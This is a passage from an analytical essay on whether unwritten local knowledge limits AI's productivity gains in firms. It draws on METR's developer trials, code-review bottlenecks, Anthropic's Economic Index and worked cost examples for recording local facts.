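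AI's lack of local knowledge could explain these answers, but so could light use. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, yet they averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI had doubled what they got done in that time, it would have added less than 4% to their output in a 40-hour week.

Some executives may also have missed a real effect. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and a gain that small would be hard to spot amid everything else that changes in a firm. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do and runs its own surveys, warns that people find it hard to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately (METR, 2026).

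### From written code to finished software

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used 300 million work records, including code changes and calendar entries, to follow AI coding tools at 718 firms from adoption to finished software. Such records are better evidence than opinions about the work. The firms adopted the tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare those that already had them with those that didn't.

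Programmers became more productive, first with coding assistants and then with agents, but some of that gain did not carry through to the finished software. A second programmer usually reviews a change before it goes into the product. After firms adopted agents, these reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that developers with AI wrote much more code but didn't release as much new software. Limited review capacity could produce a gap like this. Suppose a team's programmers write 18 changes a week and its reviewers can check 20. If agents raise the programmers' output to 30, the team can still release only 20, so writing rises by 67% but releases rise by only 11%. If each review also takes 10% longer, the reviewers can check only about 18, and the team releases no more than before.

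Local knowledge may be part of the bottleneck. A reviewer might send back a change because it breaks a rule the team knows but has never written down. But the bottleneck could also come from ordinary bugs, or from reviewers having more to read than before. Researchers could find out by counting how many of the extra comments concern unwritten rules.

The assistant in the American call-centre study avoided both problems because it was trained on existing chat records and staff could use its suggestions without waiting for a colleague's approval. That may be why its gains showed up in the finished work.

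### Developers who already knew the code

METR's first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), is more direct evidence about unwritten knowledge. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Because the projects were open-source, an AI tool could read the same code as the programmers, but it lacked whatever they had never written down.

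The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and a simulated coin toss decided for nearly all of them whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Adjusted for difficulty, tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

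Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons and found evidence for five. The programmers overestimated the tools and so probably used them too much. The tools were unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. The projects were also large and complex, which seems to have made the AI perform worse.

The remaining two reasons concern what the programmers knew. AI slowed them down more on familiar tasks, where they needed little help, but one programmer who was using a tool for the first time estimated that AI had saved three hours. Programmers also complained that the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project. One gave the example of a line that had to stay because of "this weird case of backwards compatibility", meaning that the new code still had to work with something older.

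The programmer could have explained that line in a one-sentence comment. But a project of a million lines may contain hundreds of such oddities, and nobody knows beforehand which ones the AI will run into. Von Hippel's engineers had the same difficulty deciding which facts about a factory to send to the lab.

It is unclear how much of the slowdown came from unwritten knowledge. The evidence that it contributed consists of the programmers' own comments, and the programmers had been wrong about whether AI was saving them time. The evidence on familiarity covers only the second half of the tasks, and Becker and colleagues caution that the groups are too small for firm comparisons.

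### Why the follow-up is hard to interpret

The result applied to the tools of early 2025. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant warned that citing it three months later would be a mistake. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. The new estimates appeared in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

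| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning programmers presumably knew their projects as well as before. If they did become faster with AI, better tools had made up for whatever project knowledge the AI still lacked. But both intervals for the second trial include zero effect.

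Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the trial less reliable. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. If the programmer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial finds no saving. Becker and colleagues therefore think the true gain was probably larger than their estimates, but consider the data very weak evidence of its size.

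METR has since given everyone the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning models, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results. This design prevents people from holding back tasks, but it also removes the advantage of having worked on a project for five years. It measures how much a newer model helps, and can't show whether unwritten knowledge still matters.

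Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested models on work from its own office. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The two in the title were the most capable by Epoch's own index. Missing local knowledge could explain the failure, since models of this generation have beaten experts at choosing experiments on problems that were new to everyone, but so could poor judgment or careless checking. Epoch could test whether local knowledge was the cause by writing down the background that its staff take for granted and running the same tasks again.

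### How much context companies supply

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks what people use Claude for. For the September 2025 edition, Anthropic analysed a million exchanges from customers who connect Claude to their own software. For each type of task, it compared the average length of the input, including instructions and background files, with the average length of the answer, and treated longer answers as a rough sign of more complex work.

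Across tasks, 1% more input was associated with 0.38% more output, so a task with ten times as much input would have an output about 2.4 times as long (10^0.38). Anthropic reasons that customers send only the background they need because they pay for every token, and that complex tasks therefore need a disproportionate amount of it. It concludes that access to information may limit such uses more than the model's ability does. Its example is a sales strategy for an important client, which might depend on "tacit knowledge located in the minds of account executives".

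This is almost exactly the account manager's job, but the data don't show that missing knowledge stopped anyone from automating it. They cover only requests that customers sent, so they wouldn't show a packaging company's decision to give up on an AI sales agent because nobody could tell it about the plant manager. Much of the pattern may also come from programming, where long programs need long inputs that are already on file. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it charges for input and would rather blame poor results on customers' records than on Claude.

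High prices don't seem to deter existing customers much. Computing tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks and were far more common. Among otherwise similar tasks, those that cost 10% less had only about 3% more use. Companies that found Claude too expensive to try would not be in the data.

In January, Anthropic (2026) added measures of complexity and success by having Claude assess conversations from the previous November. Success rates fell as the work became more complex, and the company roughly halved its forecast of productivity gains, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. The lower forecast is more credible because it goes against Anthropic's commercial interest. However, a complex task can fail because the model lacks information or because it lacks ability, and a falling success rate doesn't show which.

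Anthropic also notes that a single barrier, such as data that the firm can't reach or a missing regulatory approval, can prevent a deployment. Suppose a project needs the right information, security approval, an acceptable price and willing staff, and that each is independently present 80% of the time. Only 41% of projects will have all four. Supplying the right information every time would raise that to 51%, so nearly half would still lack at least one of the other three. Security alone can decide the outcome, as it did for Meta's keystroke recordings.

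### Ways to supply what is missing

Connecting a model to the company's records is the quickest method, but the agents tested on Eon's invented company often trusted the wrong record.

Written instructions can correct some of those mistakes. A company might write, for example, that the dairy's late payments in August are no cause for concern, on a page that the agent reads before each task. Many of OpenAI's business customers now store instructions and files in reusable assistants called custom GPTs, or in shared workspaces called Projects. Use of the two grew 19-fold in a year and reached about 20% of messages in ChatGPT's version for large organisations, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Report Shows Soaring Enterprise AI Adoption*. The figures come from *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), a report by OpenAI, which sells these tools. They measure how often people use the tools rather than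 how much local knowledge is stored in them, and a stored instruction may be only a preferred format for memos.

To learn what to write on the page, an AI vendor can place its own engineers with the customer, where they watch the staff work and ask about anything that looks odd. An engineer who sat beside the account manager for a week would probably see her ignore a warning about an August payment and ask her why. This is expensive. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, three months on site cost $50,000, which a large bank can justify more easily than a packaging firm.

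Interviewing employees before they leave is cheaper. It works well for knowledge that people could explain but never had a reason to, such as the cause of the August delays. It works less well for things employees don't realise are unusual, and someone who has been withholding expertise may not share it on the last day. The interview also can't cover anything that changes after the employee leaves.

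### One payment or many

Each of these methods has an initial cost, but a high initial cost only delays the general model. For a lasting advantage, the company has to keep paying:

yearly upkeep = number of facts × share that change each year × cost of finding and recording each change

Suppose a packaging company records 400 facts about its clients and a software company records 400 rules about its code, and each entry costs $20. About 20 of the client facts change every month, but only 20 of the coding rules change in a year.

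| Invented costs | Facts about clients | Rules about code |
|---|---|---|
| First recording | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Changes per year | 240 | 20 |
| Yearly upkeep | $4,800 | $400 |
| Total over five years | $32,000 | $10,000 |

The programmers' knowledge gives them an early advantage, but most of that advantage disappears once the rules are written down. The account manager is in a better position because she hears about many of the changes during her ordinary work, while anyone else would have to look for them.

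Even a recurring cost protects her only while it stays high. Software that extracted each change from her calls, at $1 per change, would cut the upkeep to $240 a year, though it would miss anything she heard over lunch.

Some of the other obstacles are closer to one-time problems. A firm with too few reviewers can hire more or automate part of the checking, and staff who resist a new tool may get used to it. The first firm to solve these problems will have a lead, but its competitors can solve them too.

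A company could log every time an employee corrects the AI about a local fact, to see whether local knowledge mostly needs to be written down once or must be continually updated. If corrections fall from 100 in the first month to two in the twelfth, the work was mostly writing down what staff already knew. If they level off at 20 a month, the company still depends on people who notice when something has changed.
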